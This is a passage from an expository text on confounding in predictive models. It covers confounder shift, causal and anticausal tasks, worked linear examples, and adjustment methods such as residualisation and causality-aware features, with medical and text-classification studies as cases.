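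After adjustment, 1,198 associations (27%) remained significant with an odds ratio above 1. Fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations, including nearly all those with liver disease, while cirrhosis kept six of its nine associations with liver disease. This agrees with what doctors know about these conditions, so the procedure evidently removes some confounding.

The procedure doesn't ensure that the adjustment set meets either of the back-door conditions. To block the back-door paths, the set has to account for the common causes of the feature and the disease, but the procedure ranks candidates only by their association with the disease. The correlation limit then excludes those most strongly associated with the tested feature, which may include its most important causes. For example, liver disease can cause an enlarged spleen, but the limit excluded it from the adjustment because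 the correlation between the two was 0.46. The association between an enlarged spleen and later liver cancer remained after the automatic adjustment in all four groups of patients that Holland and colleagues studied, but it weakened when they adjusted for cirrhosis and other liver findings in a separate analysis.

The adjustment may also break the ban on descendants, because the features describe a patient's condition at about the same time and the data rarely show which came first. The correlation limit would admit a mediator with a correlation of 0.3. When the tested feature was hardening of the aorta, the limit excluded one related feature with a correlation of 0.41 but admitted others with correlations of 0.31 to 0.34. If an association disappears after such an adjustment, it may have been confounded, or the adjustment may have blocked part of a real effect.

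Everyone in the data also had an abdominal scan, so some of the associations may come from selection, as in Berkson's hospital example.

Holland and colleagues present the associations that survived adjustment as candidates for further study and state that surviving adjustment doesn't establish causation. They report that the results were sensitive to the correlation limit and recommend that future work choose confounders using knowledge of how the diseases develop.

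## When a predictive model must adjust for a confounder

A model that only predicts can often use a confounded association without adjustment, as with the raw pass rates in the school example. If the people in deployment resemble those in the training data, and only accuracy matters, adjusting for a confounder discards useful information.

Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, predicted which participants in the UK Biobank health study smoked, training models on 90,000 people and testing them on 9,000. When they regressed the features on age and kept only the residuals, the predictions got worse in every comparison, even when the training and test groups differed in age. They also argue that a biomarker's association with a disease is useful whether or not it is causal. For example, a raised temperature helps with a diagnosis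 whether it causes the illness or results from it.

Relying on a confounder can improve a model's predictions, but it can make them worse if the confounding is absent from new data. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with an artificial confounder, a translucent watermark that they put on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs. They trained networks to tell dogs from cats and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. On new photographs with the same pattern of watermarks, these networks scored 0.92, compared with 0.89 for networks trained on photographs where the watermark was equally common on both animals. When the watermark was equally common on both animals in the test photographs too, the confounded networks fell to 0.79, while the others stayed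 at 0.89.

Chaibub Neto accepts that, strictly speaking, nobody should adjust for a confounder that improves predictions and whose effects stay the same in deployment. He adjusts anyway because confounding often comes from how researchers collected the data, and such confounding tends not to last.

### Reasons to adjust

Confounder shift is a change between training and deployment in how the confounder and the label are associated. An ordinary held-out test cannot detect it, because the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system*, the protocol for a study of software that grades prostate biopsies, describes this risk. The study's patient groups differed in cancer severity, and different scanners digitised their samples. A model could learn to associate the look of one scanner's images with a particular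 grade and still score well on any validation data with the same pattern.

Even without a shift, an analyst may need to adjust to support a claim that a model detects the disease itself. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported that software could detect the infection from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) counted 93 such papers, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. They then collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, and their own classifier reached an AUROC of 0.846. But most of these people had taken the test because they had symptoms. Among infected and uninfected people matched on age, gender and reported symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.619. The researchers attribute part of the remaining performance to confounders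 they hadn't measured.

The same question arises for models that infer a tumour's genetic features from images of tissue, as a cheap alternative to molecular tests. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, found that biomarkers in the training data depend strongly on one another and on other clinical features, so the models don't isolate any single one. In *Assessing Genotype-Phenotype Correlations with Deep Learning in Colorectal Cancer*, a model predicted alterations in the gene RNF43 with an AUROC of 0.86. But the biomarkers it predicted well were largely associated with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that changes how a tumour looks. A patient with the instability but a normal RNF43 gene might get the wrong result. Because doctors choose treatments by biomarker, this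 error could affect the patient's treatment even if the model is accurate on average.

The confounder may also be a variable that should not influence the prediction, such as sex or race. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans. Sex is correlated with misuse for social reasons, and a network can infer sex from a scan even if sex is not a separate input. The network will then assign a higher probability of misuse to any male-looking brain, even one that shows no sign of the disorder.

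### Causal and anticausal tasks

How to adjust for a confounder depends on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls a task causal if the model predicts an effect from its causes, and anticausal if it predicts a cause from its effects. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

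In a causal task without confounding, P(y|x) describes a mechanism, so we have no reason to expect it to change when the distribution of inputs changes. In an anticausal task, the mechanism is P(x|y), and P(y|x) also depends on how common each label is. If a disease becomes rarer, patients with the same symptoms become less likely to have it, even though the disease still causes those symptoms in the same way.

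Schölkopf and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects both X and Y. Chaibub Neto's confounded anticausal task adds a variable Z that meets the active-path definition of a confounder. In the Parkinson's example, Z is age, and the features come from a phone's accelerometer, which records how people walk. The joint distribution is the product of P(z,y), which describes how age and disease are associated, and P(x|z,y), which describes how they affect walking.

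Selection can change P(z,y) without changing any effect of age or disease. The hypothetical smartphone study from before enrolled 20% of patients, 10% of healthy young people and 2% of healthy old people. Suppose the disease instead affects 5% of the young and 15% of the old. A second study also enrols 20% of patients, but it finds its healthy volunteers mainly through retirement clubs, so it enrols 2% of the healthy young and 20% of the healthy old.

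| | Share of the young with the disease | Share of the old with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 5% | 15% |
| Smartphone study | 10% | 64% |
| Retirement-club study | 34% | 15% |

The smartphone study exaggerates the association between age and disease, and the retirement-club study reverses it. A model that learned in the smartphone study to treat signs of age as signs of disease would do badly on people from the retirement clubs. Recruitment can distort associations this much in real data. In Coppock and colleagues' data, the correlation between symptoms and COVID-19 was 0.66, compared with 0.15 in a random sample of the general population.

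Chaibub Neto argues that in medical diagnosis P(z,y) changes much more often than P(x|z,y), which would change only if the disease affected similar people's bodies differently from place to place. This claim is plausible for symptoms but less so for measurements of them. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there records the same patients differently. The remedy is to calibrate the equipment, and adjusting for age or sex would not help.

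The direction of the task also determines what a prediction free of Z's influence should look like. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, require that the prediction would be the same if Z had been set to another value and the features had changed accordingly. No one can observe those alternative features, but the requirement has consequences that an analyst can check:

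- In an anticausal task, the prediction must be independent of Z among cases with the same label.
- In a causal task where a hidden common cause links Z and Y, the prediction must be independent of Z outright.

Fairness researchers call these conditions equalised odds and demographic parity, and often treat the choice between them as purely ethical. Veitch and colleagues show that the choice also depends on the causal diagram, though they leave open whether the diagram should settle the ethical question. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard more information than necessary or fail to remove the influence of Z.

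### A worked example of confounder shift

In a simple linear version of the Parkinson's task, let Z be age, Y the severity of the disease and X a measure of slow walking:

X = 0.5Z + 0.4Y + noise

All variables have mean 0, Z and Y have variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.35. The correlation ρ between Z and Y is 0.6 in training and −0.6 in deployment, because the two groups of people were recruited differently. The equation for X stays the same. It follows that

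Var(X) = 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.35 + 0.4ρ = 0.76 + 0.4ρ and Cov(X,Y) = 0.4 + 0.5ρ

so the variance of X is 1.00 in training and 0.52 in deployment, and its covariance with Y falls from 0.70 to 0.10.

Chaibub Neto analyses such cases with the formula for the mean squared error of a model that predicts Y as bX:

error = Var(Y) + b²Var(X) − 2b Cov(X,Y)

If the model uses X, the best b in training is 0.70 / 1.00 = 0.70. The error is 1 + 0.49 − 0.98 = 0.51 in training and 1 + 0.49 × 0.52 − 1.4 × 0.10 = 1.11 in deployment. The model therefore does worse in deployment than predicting the average severity for everyone, which would give an error of 1.00.

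The best-fitting model in training that uses both X and Z predicts 0.566X + 0.181Z, with an error of 0.50. In deployment, its predictions have a variance of 0.253 and a covariance with Y of −0.052, so the error is 1 + 0.253 + 0.104 = 1.36.

Subtracting the influence of age from X gives X − 0.5Z, which equals 0.4Y + noise. Its variance is 0.51 and its covariance with Y is 0.4, and neither depends on ρ. The best b is therefore 0.4 / 0.51 = 0.784, and the error is 1 − 0.16 / 0.51 = 0.69 in both settings.

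Giving the model the confounder as an input therefore made it more fragile, not less. Rewriting all three predictions in terms of X − 0.5Z shows why:

| Inputs | Prediction | Error in training | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70(X − 0.5Z) + 0.35Z | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| X and Z | 0.57(X − 0.5Z) + 0.46Z | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| X − 0.5Z | 0.78(X − 0.5Z) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The model with both inputs subtracts the influence of age on walking, but then adds 0.46Z because older people in the training data tended to have more severe disease. In deployment that association is reversed, so the added term shifts predictions in the wrong direction. An analyst who estimates a causal effect by regression keeps only the coefficient of X, whereas a prediction also uses the term for Z.

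The stable model has a higher error in training, 0.69 instead of about 0.50. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how far the correlation ρ is likely to move. The stable model has a lower error than the model using X once ρ falls below 0.25, and a lower error than the model using X and Z once ρ falls below about 0.33. A modest shift, such as from 0.6 to 0.5, would not justify the adjustment on grounds of accuracy.

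If the analyst knew that ρ would be −0.6, they could do better still by refitting the model that uses X and Z for that correlation, which would bring its error back to 0.50. Subtracting the influence of age makes sense when the correlation may change unpredictably.

The subtraction also has to happen in deployment, which requires recording every new person's age. Chaibub Neto stresses that removing the confounder's influence from the training features alone isn't enough. In this example, a model trained on X − 0.5Z but applied to raw X would have an error of 1.16 in deployment, slightly worse than with no adjustment.

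### When only the confounder's own distribution changes

These results seem to conflict with those of Dockès and colleagues, who found that removing the influence of age made predictions worse even when the test group was older or younger. They drew training and test groups with different age distributions from the same participants, so people of any given age were as likely to smoke in one group as in the other. The results differ because the relationship between age and disease changed in the worked example.

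Suppose, in the same equations, that age now affects the disease in the same way everywhere, so that Y = 0.6Z plus an independent disturbance, and that the people in deployment are one standard deviation older on average. Their average severity rises to 0.6. The model using X and Z predicts this average exactly and keeps its error of 0.50, and the error of the model using X rises only to 0.52. The model using X − 0.5Z, which protected against a change in the correlation, has the largest error here. It predicts an average severity of 0.19, and its error rises from 0.69 to 0.86.

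In general, P(y|x,z) depends on P(y|z) and P(x|y,z) but not on P(z). An analyst should therefore add the confounder z as an input if only P(z) changes, and remove its influence if P(y|z) changes unpredictably. Dockès and colleagues' experiments are good evidence about changes in P(z), but they don't test changes in P(y|z).

Butler and colleagues, in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), use "confounder shift" for a change in the distribution of an unmeasured confounder. Their example is disease severity, which influences both the treatment patients get and whether they recover. If patients arrive more severely ill than before, the association between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment is just as effective. A model can't include severity if it is unmeasured, but measured variables may carry information about it. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in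 *When Shift Happens* (2025), found that adding proxies for hidden confounders helps under such shifts. They also use hidden confounding to explain why models trained on all available covariates often do better in new settings than models restricted to causal covariates.

### A decision guide

The table applies to anticausal tasks, in which the label Y affects the features X. "Remove" means taking Z's influence out of the features in both training and deployment.

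| Role of Z | Keep or add as an input if… | Remove if… |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause (Z → X, Z → Y) | P(y\|z) will stay the same and only accuracy matters | P(y\|z) may change, the model must detect the disease itself, or Z is a sensitive variable |
| Mediator (Y → Z → X) | Y will keep affecting Z in the same way, and any real effect of Y counts | P(z\|y) varies between sites, the claim is about a signal beyond Z, or Z is a sensitive variable |
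| Common effect (X → Z ← Y) | Z is known when the model makes its prediction, and its mechanism is stable | Never; leave Z out of the inputs instead |
| Cause of the features only (Z → X) | Z is measured and affects X in the same way everywhere | Selection has linked Z to Y in the training data |

Whether to adjust for a mediator often depends on the model's purpose. COVID-19 causes symptoms, and the symptoms change how people sound, so a classifier that detects a cough is responding to a real effect of the disease. But people can report a cough without any software. Coppock and colleagues simulated screening in a general population where 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. A model that used reported symptoms, age and gender had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for recordings alone and 0.787 for all of these inputs combined. Adjusting for symptoms is appropriate when judging whether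 recordings are worth collecting, because what matters is their small gain over what people can report.

A mediator can also be unstable. Dermatologists mark the skin around suspicious moles, and the marks appear in photographs used to train melanoma detectors. The marks are an effect of the disease's appearance, but Butler and colleagues note that marking habits differ between doctors and institutions. They suggest editing the marks out of the training images or training the model to ignore them.

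A common effect does not influence the features, so there is nothing to remove from them. It can still be a useful input. The cafeteria's wet-floor sign, for example, helps someone who sees no spilled tea infer that it rained, but the inference fails if the cafeteria starts leaving the sign out all day. If the common effect is enrolment in the study, every case in the training data has the same value of it, and the analyst has to treat the variables that enrolment has linked to the label, such as age, as if they were common causes.

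Variables that affect only the features are the easiest case. If age and disease were uncorrelated in the worked example, a model using only X would have an error of 0.79. Adding Z would reduce the error to 0.69 because the model could subtract the part of slow walking due to age. Here, adding Z to the model gives the same predictions as subtracting its influence from X. Clark and colleagues call such variables suppressors and point out that an optimal model must use them. A watermark that is equally common on cats and dogs can be a suppressor, because a network that detects it can correct for it.

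An input can be unreliable if a local policy determines its value. Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years, with a prescription for the drug donepezil among its inputs. In a clinic that prescribes the drug only to patients with advanced symptoms, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near. A model that learned this pattern would predict severe dementia too often in a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) recommends leaving out variables with an unstable active path to the label. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) instead proposes predicting as if someone had set the unstable variable from outside, which would ignore the clinic's prescribing policy but could keep information about the drug's effect.

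If P(x|y,z) is also likely to change, for example because new phones have different sensors, neither adding age nor subtracting its old influence is safe without data from the new setting.

In causal tasks, where X affects Y, adding a common cause Z as an input is usually right even if its association with the features changes, because P(y|x,z) is then the mechanism that produces the label, provided that no hidden variable also affects Y and the features. Removing every association between the prediction and Z can do harm. Pfeuffer and colleagues note that ageing changes the brain and that some of these changes may raise the risk of disease. A model whose predictions had to be uncorrelated with age would miss that part of the risk, even though the brain changes are visible in the scan.

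## Methods for removing a confounder's influence from predictions

Subtracting the influence of age from slow walking was easy in the worked example because we knew the equation for X. In practice, an analyst has only the features, labels and confounder values of a sample of people, and must estimate what to subtract. Researchers have proposed several methods, which don't all remove the same thing. On the worked example, the methods below have deployment errors from 0.60 to 1.05, compared with 1.11 for the unadjusted model and 0.69 for the model that subtracts exactly the influence of age.

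### Averaging predictions over the confounder

The idea of using the adjustment formula inside a text classifier dates from 2016. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, describe their earlier method and extend it. The basic version has three steps:

1. Train a classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict the label Y from the text X and the confounder Z together.
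2. For a new text, compute the prediction once for each possible value of Z.
3. Average these predictions, weighting each by how common that value of Z is in the training data: Σ P(y|x,z)P(z).

The method needs the confounder's value for every training text, but not for new ones.

Landeiro and Culotta tested the adjustment by predicting whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles from the words in their tweets, with gender as the confounder. They sampled from 6,000 users so that the association between gender and city differed between the training and test data, while the overall shares of women and New Yorkers stayed the same. When the association was strong in training and weak in testing, the adjustment raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.79 to 0.85. In a second task, predicting which of 4,084 users smoked, the adjusted classifier scored about 0.05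 lower than an ordinary one when the confounder's association with smoking was the same in training and testing.

To see why the method can work, suppose most of the New Yorkers in the training data are women. An ordinary classifier then treats words that women use more often as evidence of living in New York. Once gender is an input, those words add little information about the city, so the classifier gives them less weight, while a word like "Brooklyn" keeps its weight. Averaging over gender removes gender's own contribution.

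However, a word whose frequency depends on both city and gender also keeps its weight, and it carries some of gender's influence into the prediction. The worked example is an extreme case, because its only feature, slow walking, depends on both age and disease. The model with both inputs predicts 0.566X + 0.181Z. Age has mean 0, so averaging over it leaves 0.566X. This prediction has an error of 0.53 in training and 1.05 in deployment, where it still does worse than predicting the average severity for everyone.

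Averaging can also remove a useful correction. In the version of the worked example where age and disease are uncorrelated, adding age as an input reduces the error from 0.79 to 0.69. Averaging the predictions over age then raises it to 0.84.

### Is the average a causal effect?

When the label causes the text, the sum in step 3 does not give P(y|do(x)), even though it has the same form as the formula for it. Moving to New York, for example, changes what people tweet about, but tweeting about Brooklyn doesn't change where they live. P(y|do(x)) therefore equals P(y) for every text, whereas the sum varies with the text, which it must do to be useful for classification.

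The back-door criterion gives the same answer. The arrow from Y to X is itself a back-door path, because it points into X, and it can't be blocked because there is no variable on it. Landeiro and Culotta state that their confounder meets the criterion, but this could be true only if the label didn't cause the text, for example if the label recorded a reader's reaction.

The sum is better understood as a prediction that doesn't use the text as evidence about Z. An ordinary prediction from the text alone equals Σ P(y|x,z)P(z|x), in which words typical of women raise the weight on z = woman. Replacing P(z|x) with P(z) stops the classifier from using the text to predict gender and then using gender to predict the city. This may make the classifier more robust, but the back-door criterion doesn't guarantee it, so support for the method has to come from experiments.

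### Clinical notes from two institutions

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 4,405 passages from medical records. The label was whether a passage recorded past or current drug abuse, and the confounder was the passage's source. The paper calls its diagram of the task "non-causal". Drug abuse was recorded in 41.1% of the passages from the University of Washington and 19.8% of those from MIMIC, a collection of intensive care records, probably because of how researchers had selected the notes. A classifier trained on both sources could learn to treat the writing style of the Washington notes as a sign of drug abuse.

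Ding and colleagues trained the classifiers on data in which 50% of the Washington passages and 20% of the MIMIC passages were positive, then tested them on almost 1,300 combinations of other percentages. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier finds most of the positive passages with few false alarms.

| Change in the test data | Classifier using single words | Classifier using sentence embeddings |
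|---|---|---|
| Many more of the positives come from MIMIC | Adjustment helps by 0.02–0.04 | Adjustment helps by 0.04–0.06 |
| Even more of the positives come from Washington | Adjustment hurts by 0.01–0.02 | Adjustment hurts by 0.01–0.02 |

This asymmetry should be expected, though Ding and colleagues leave it as a question for further work. In the second row, the association between source and label keeps its direction and becomes stronger, so relying on it improves a classifier's predictions. Adjustment protects against the association weakening or reversing, and it reduced performance only slightly here.

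Sentence embeddings, which use a language model to represent a passage as 384 numbers, gave the best scores when the test data matched the training data. But they lost more accuracy than single words did under large shifts, even with the adjustment. Ding and colleagues suggest that logistic regression may be too simple to make full use of embeddings. Another possible reason is that compressing a passage into 384 numbers mixes signs of drug abuse with signs of the source, so the classifier can't reduce the weight of one without affecting the other.

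The strength of regularisation also matters. Regularisation penalises large coefficients, so the classifier may spread the source's influence over many words instead of assigning it to the source variable. Ding and colleagues therefore code the source as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, so that a small coefficient can capture its influence. Using 1 or 100 in place of 10 made the results more variable.

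### When nobody recorded the confounder

Twitter doesn't record its users' gender, so adjusting for it requires another classifier to predict it. Landeiro and Culotta's main contribution in 2017 was a way to adjust for a confounder that has to be predicted. Using the predicted genders directly doesn't work well, because wrong predictions make the association between gender and city look weaker than it is. The main classifier then gives too little weight to gender and too much to gendered words. Landeiro and Culotta measured robustness by the standard deviation of the F1 score across shifts of different sizes. It rose from 0.028 with the true genders to 0.062 when they made 20% of them wrong.

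Their remedy starts by estimating the true correlation between gender and city:

estimated correlation = observed correlation × √(1 + V_error / V_Z)

Here V_Z is the variance of the confounder and V_error is the variance of the errors in predicting it. The analyst can estimate both from the gender classifier's training data. An algorithm then changes some of the predicted genders so that their correlation with the city approaches the estimate. Using a gender classifier with an F1 score of 0.784, this reduced the standard deviation from 0.064 to 0.021, and the results were comparable to those with the true genders.

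The remedy fails when the gender classifier is poor. With a classifier whose F1 score was 0.557, it raised the standard deviation from 0.072 to 0.124. Discarding users whose gender was uncertain is simpler, but it helped little even with the best gender classifier. Requiring 90% confidence would also have removed about half of the training data.

### Residualisation

Many researchers adjust the features before training instead. Residualisation regresses each feature on the confounder and uses the residual as the new feature. The regression doesn't use the label, but the analyst needs the confounder's value for every new person. Chaibub Neto cites a review that calls residualisation perhaps the most common way to deal with confounding in brain imaging.

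Residualisation removes part of the signal along with the confounding. In the worked example, X = 0.5Z + 0.4Y + noise, and the correlation between age and disease is 0.6 in training. A regression of slow walking on age alone has a slope of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74. The first term is the effect of age, and the second arises because older people in the training data have more severe disease, which also slows them down. Subtracting 0.74Z therefore removes some of the effect of the disease.

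The best prediction from the residualised feature is 0.57(X − 0.74Z). Its error in training is 0.86, compared with 0.69 for the model that subtracts only 0.5Z. In deployment, where the correlation is −0.6, the residualised prediction's error falls to 0.60.

At first sight, that makes residualisation the best method for this shift. But the improvement depends on the direction of the shift, as rewriting the prediction shows:

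0.57(X − 0.74Z) = 0.57(X − 0.5Z) − 0.14Z

The last term lowers the predicted severity for older people. This was wrong in training, where older people had more severe disease, but happens to be right in deployment, where theirs is less severe. If r is the correlation between age and disease in the new data, the error is about 0.73 + 0.21r, which would rise to 0.92 if the correlation strengthened to 0.9. Residualisation beats the stable model only when r is below about −0.2, which requires the confounding to reverse.

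The result also depends on how the analyst treats new data. If they repeat the regression on the people in deployment, the slope is 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.26, and the error returns to 0.86. If the correlation in deployment were 0, the error would be 0.71.

Another way to see what residualisation does is to split the best prediction from walking and age in the training data into two parts:

0.566X + 0.181Z = 0.6Z + 0.566(X − 0.74Z)

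The first part is the severity expected from a person's age alone. The second, the residualised prediction, estimates how far the person's severity differs from that expectation. It is sensible to use when asking whether walking adds any information about severity beyond age, but it is a poor prediction of severity itself because it leaves out the first part.

Residualised features also have the wrong pattern of independences for an anticausal task. They are uncorrelated with age overall but correlated with it among people with the same severity, as they would be if severity were a common effect of age and walking. Chaibub Neto points out that no diagram in which the disease affects walking implies this pattern.

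### Causality-aware features

Chaibub Neto proposed an alternative in 2020 for anticausal tasks. It subtracts only the part of each feature that the confounder contributes:

1. In the training data, regress each feature on the label and the confounder together.
2. Subtract the confounder's coefficient times the confounder from the feature, and leave the label's part and the residual in place.
3. Train the model on these new features.
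4. For each new person, subtract the confounder's part using the coefficient from the training data.

Step 4 doesn't require the new person's label. In the worked example, the regression in step 1 recovers the coefficients 0.4 and 0.5, and the new feature is X − 0.5Z.

The procedure approximates an intervention that removes only the arrow from Z to X, whereas the usual intervention removes all the arrows into X. Chaibub Neto describes the result as a world in which age no longer influences the symptom but the disease still does.

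A short calculation compares the signal left by the two methods. Let every variable have mean 0 and variance 1, let r be the correlation between label and confounder, and let the feature be

X = gY + hZ + W

where g is the effect of the label, h is the effect of the confounder and W is independent noise. The covariance of the raw feature with the label is g + hr, and hr is the spurious part.

The causality-aware feature is X − hZ = gY + W. Its covariance with the label is g, the label's own effect.

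For residualisation, the slope of X on Z alone is h + gr. The new feature is therefore X − (h + gr)Z = gY − grZ + W. Since Z has a covariance of r with Y, the covariance of this feature with the label is

g − gr × r = g(1 − r²)

With g = 0.4 and r = 0.6, residualisation reduces the covariance from 0.4 to 0.256. With r = 0.9, only 19% of the original covariance would remain. The loss is greatest when confounding is strongest, which is also when researchers are most likely to adjust.

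Chaibub Neto proved that the same inequality holds for each feature, however many features and confounders there are. He also proved that causality-aware features give an equal or lower mean squared error in linear models with one or two features, if the data distribution doesn't shift between training and testing. For more than two features, this remains a conjecture.

An analyst needs to know only which variables are confounders and which are mediators, not how the features affect one another or how the confounders do. If one feature influences another, the regression for the second includes any effect of the confounder that passes through the first, so the subtraction removes that effect too. Subtracting the mediators' parts as well as the confounders' would leave only the label's direct effect.

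### Tests of causality-aware features

In one set of simulations, Chaibub Neto trained models on data in which the covariance between confounder and label was 0.8, and tested them on nine datasets in which it ranged from 0.8 down to −0.8. The error with causality-aware features was the same on all nine datasets as long as the label's variance stayed constant. When that variance rose from 1 to 3, the error changed, but less than with the alternatives.

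One alternative adjusted the features only in training. Another removed the association between confounder and label from the training data but left the features unchanged. In the worked example, retraining on data in which age and disease are uncorrelated would give the prediction 0.53X, with an error of 1.04 in deployment. The model would no longer learn to rely on age, but new people's walking would still depend on their age.

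A later study compared causality-aware features with residualised ones in 1,000 simulated regression tasks and 1,000 classification tasks, each with two features and two confounders. Without a shift, the causality-aware features did at least as well in every simulation, even when the true relationships were curved and both methods wrongly assumed straight lines. Under shifts, the error varied much more across test sets with residualised features than with causality-aware ones.

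When the true relationships were curved, adjusting with straight lines often left the causality-aware predictions associated with the confounder among cases with the same label. Replacing the straight lines with a flexible curve for each variable fixed this, but it also increased the error, because confounding had been helping the predictions in these simulations. An analyst who chose between the two versions by test error would therefore have picked the one that did not fully remove the confounding.

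Even when it fits curves, the method assumes that the effects of the label and the confounder are additive. If Parkinson's disease slowed old people more than young ones, subtracting one curve for age would not remove all of age's influence. The method also assumes that the confounder affects the features the same way in new data, and that no unmeasured confounders distort the regression in step 1.

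All of these tests use simulated data that either satisfies the assumption of additive effects or breaks it in ways that Chaibub Neto chose. They confirm the algebra but give little evidence of how often real features come close enough to the assumption.

Chaibub Neto also extended the method to deep networks. The analyst first trains an accurate network, then applies the linear adjustment to the features in its last hidden layer. He expected this to work because a classification network's output layer is essentially a logistic regression, so training produces features that fit such a model well. That is a reason to expect a simple relationship between features and label, but the adjustment also needs a simple relationship between confounder and features, which training doesn't guarantee.

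### Control variables in the last layer

Pfeuffer and colleagues start from the opposite equation. They model the label given the features, as a sum of separate contributions:

E(Y|X,Z) = constant + f(X) + k(Z)

Here f(X) is the contribution of an image, such as a brain scan, and k(Z) is the contribution of a covariate, such as age. A network trained on images alone doesn't learn f(X). Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it learns

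f(X) + E(k(Z)|X)

The second term is omitted-variable bias. It is the part of the covariate's contribution that the network can infer from the image.

For example, let X measure shrinkage of the brain, let Z be age and let Y be the severity of a disease that shrinkage promotes. Suppose that X = 0.6Z + noise and Y = 0.5X + 0.3Z + noise, with all three variables standardised. A model given only X predicts 0.5X + 0.3 × 0.6X = 0.68X. The coefficient of 0.68 overstates the contribution of shrinkage, which is 0.5, because a shrunken brain also indicates old age, which raises severity in other ways.

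The textbook remedy is to add age to the regression as a control variable, but this is difficult with a deep network. The network can use whatever it infers about age from the image to imitate the contribution of age, so many different divisions of the prediction between f and k may fit the training data equally well. Pfeuffer and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error in f. Let m be the highest correlation between any function of the image and any function of the covariate. The mean squared error in the estimate of f can be up to 1/(1 − m²) times the model's error in estimating E(Y|X,Z), which is about five times for m = 0.9. If the image reveals the covariate perfectly, there is no limit.

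They therefore train in sequence instead of all at once:

1. Train a network on part of the data, without the covariate.
2. Run the rest of the data through the network and record the features in its last hidden layer.
3. On this second part of the data, fit a new last layer that predicts the label from the features and the covariate, with a penalty on large coefficients for the features.
4. Swap the roles of the parts and average the resulting models, as in double machine learning.
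5. To predict for a new image, average the predictions over the distribution of the covariate.

Step 5 uses the same sum as Landeiro and Culotta's classifier. An analyst who knows the age distribution in the new setting can use it instead of the training data's.

In simulations with small artificial images, ordinary networks stayed biased no matter how much data they had, and the bias grew as the covariate's effect got stronger. With the control variable, the bias shrank towards zero as the data increased, no matter how strong the effect was. The sequential procedure also needed less data than fitting the network and the covariate's effect together, and its accuracy depended less on the size of the network.

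The simulations also showed that, as the theory predicts, more data didn't improve the estimate of f when the image revealed the covariate perfectly. Noise in the measured covariate left some bias even in large samples. When the covariate had a curved effect but the analyst controlled for it with a straight line, the bias grew with more data, because a better-trained network finds more of the leftover effect in the image.

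### A test on brain scans

Pfeuffer and colleagues then predicted high alcohol consumption from brain scans in the UK Biobank. They resampled the training data so that age was strongly associated with consumption, and the test data so that it wasn't. For comparison, they trained every method on data without the added association. The table shows the AUROC on the test data, after averaging over age for the methods that use a person's age when making a prediction.

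| Method | Trained on balanced data | Trained on confounded data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.702 | 0.614 |
| Age as an extra input, trained jointly | 0.708 | 0.612 |
| Last-layer features residualised on age | 0.694 | 0.624 |
| Age as a control, same data for both stages | 0.691 | 0.635 |
| Linear information about age erased from features | 0.693 | 0.642 |
| Last layer retrained on groups balanced by age | 0.645 | 0.672 |
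| Age as a control, separate data for each stage | 0.710 | 0.686 |

The full procedure recovered most of the loss from confounding. Much of its advantage came from using separate data for the two stages. Averaging over age was also essential, since the same model scored only 0.560 when it used each person's real age. This agrees with the worked example, in which adding the confounder as an input made the model more fragile. Retraining on balanced groups came closest, but it required dividing people into age bands and becomes impractical with many covariates.

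However, the networks may not have been detecting alcohol use. Pfeuffer and colleagues also resampled the data so that consumption was strongly associated with sex, making sex the signal for the networks to find. Brain scans reveal sex fairly clearly, so a network could predict consumption well by recognising sex and ignoring age. The experiment is good evidence that the method can suppress one trait while keeping another, but weaker evidence that it would help to find subtle signs of a disorder.

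### Adversarial training and other ways to decorrelate

Most methods for deep networks are designed to make the predictions uncorrelated with the covariate, rather than to estimate the covariate's contribution. Some do this after training, by residualising the network's predictions or features. Adversarial methods do it during training, when a second network is trained to predict the covariate from the first network's features or predictions, and the first network incurs a penalty if the second is accurate. The analyst must choose the size of the penalty, which trades accuracy against independence from the covariate.

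Pfeuffer and colleagues argue that all such methods estimate the wrong quantity, because they discard the risk that comes from age-related changes in the brain. In the brain example, shrinkage contributes 0.5X, of which age explains 0.5 × 0.6Z = 0.3Z. The best prediction uncorrelated with age omits that part, leaving 0.5(X − 0.6Z), which compares each person's brain with what is typical for their age.

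Residualising after training removes the prediction's correlation with age but doesn't correct its slope. The ordinary network predicts 0.68X, and residualising gives 0.68(X − 0.6Z). The slope in X is still 36% too steep because the network learned it without age in the model.

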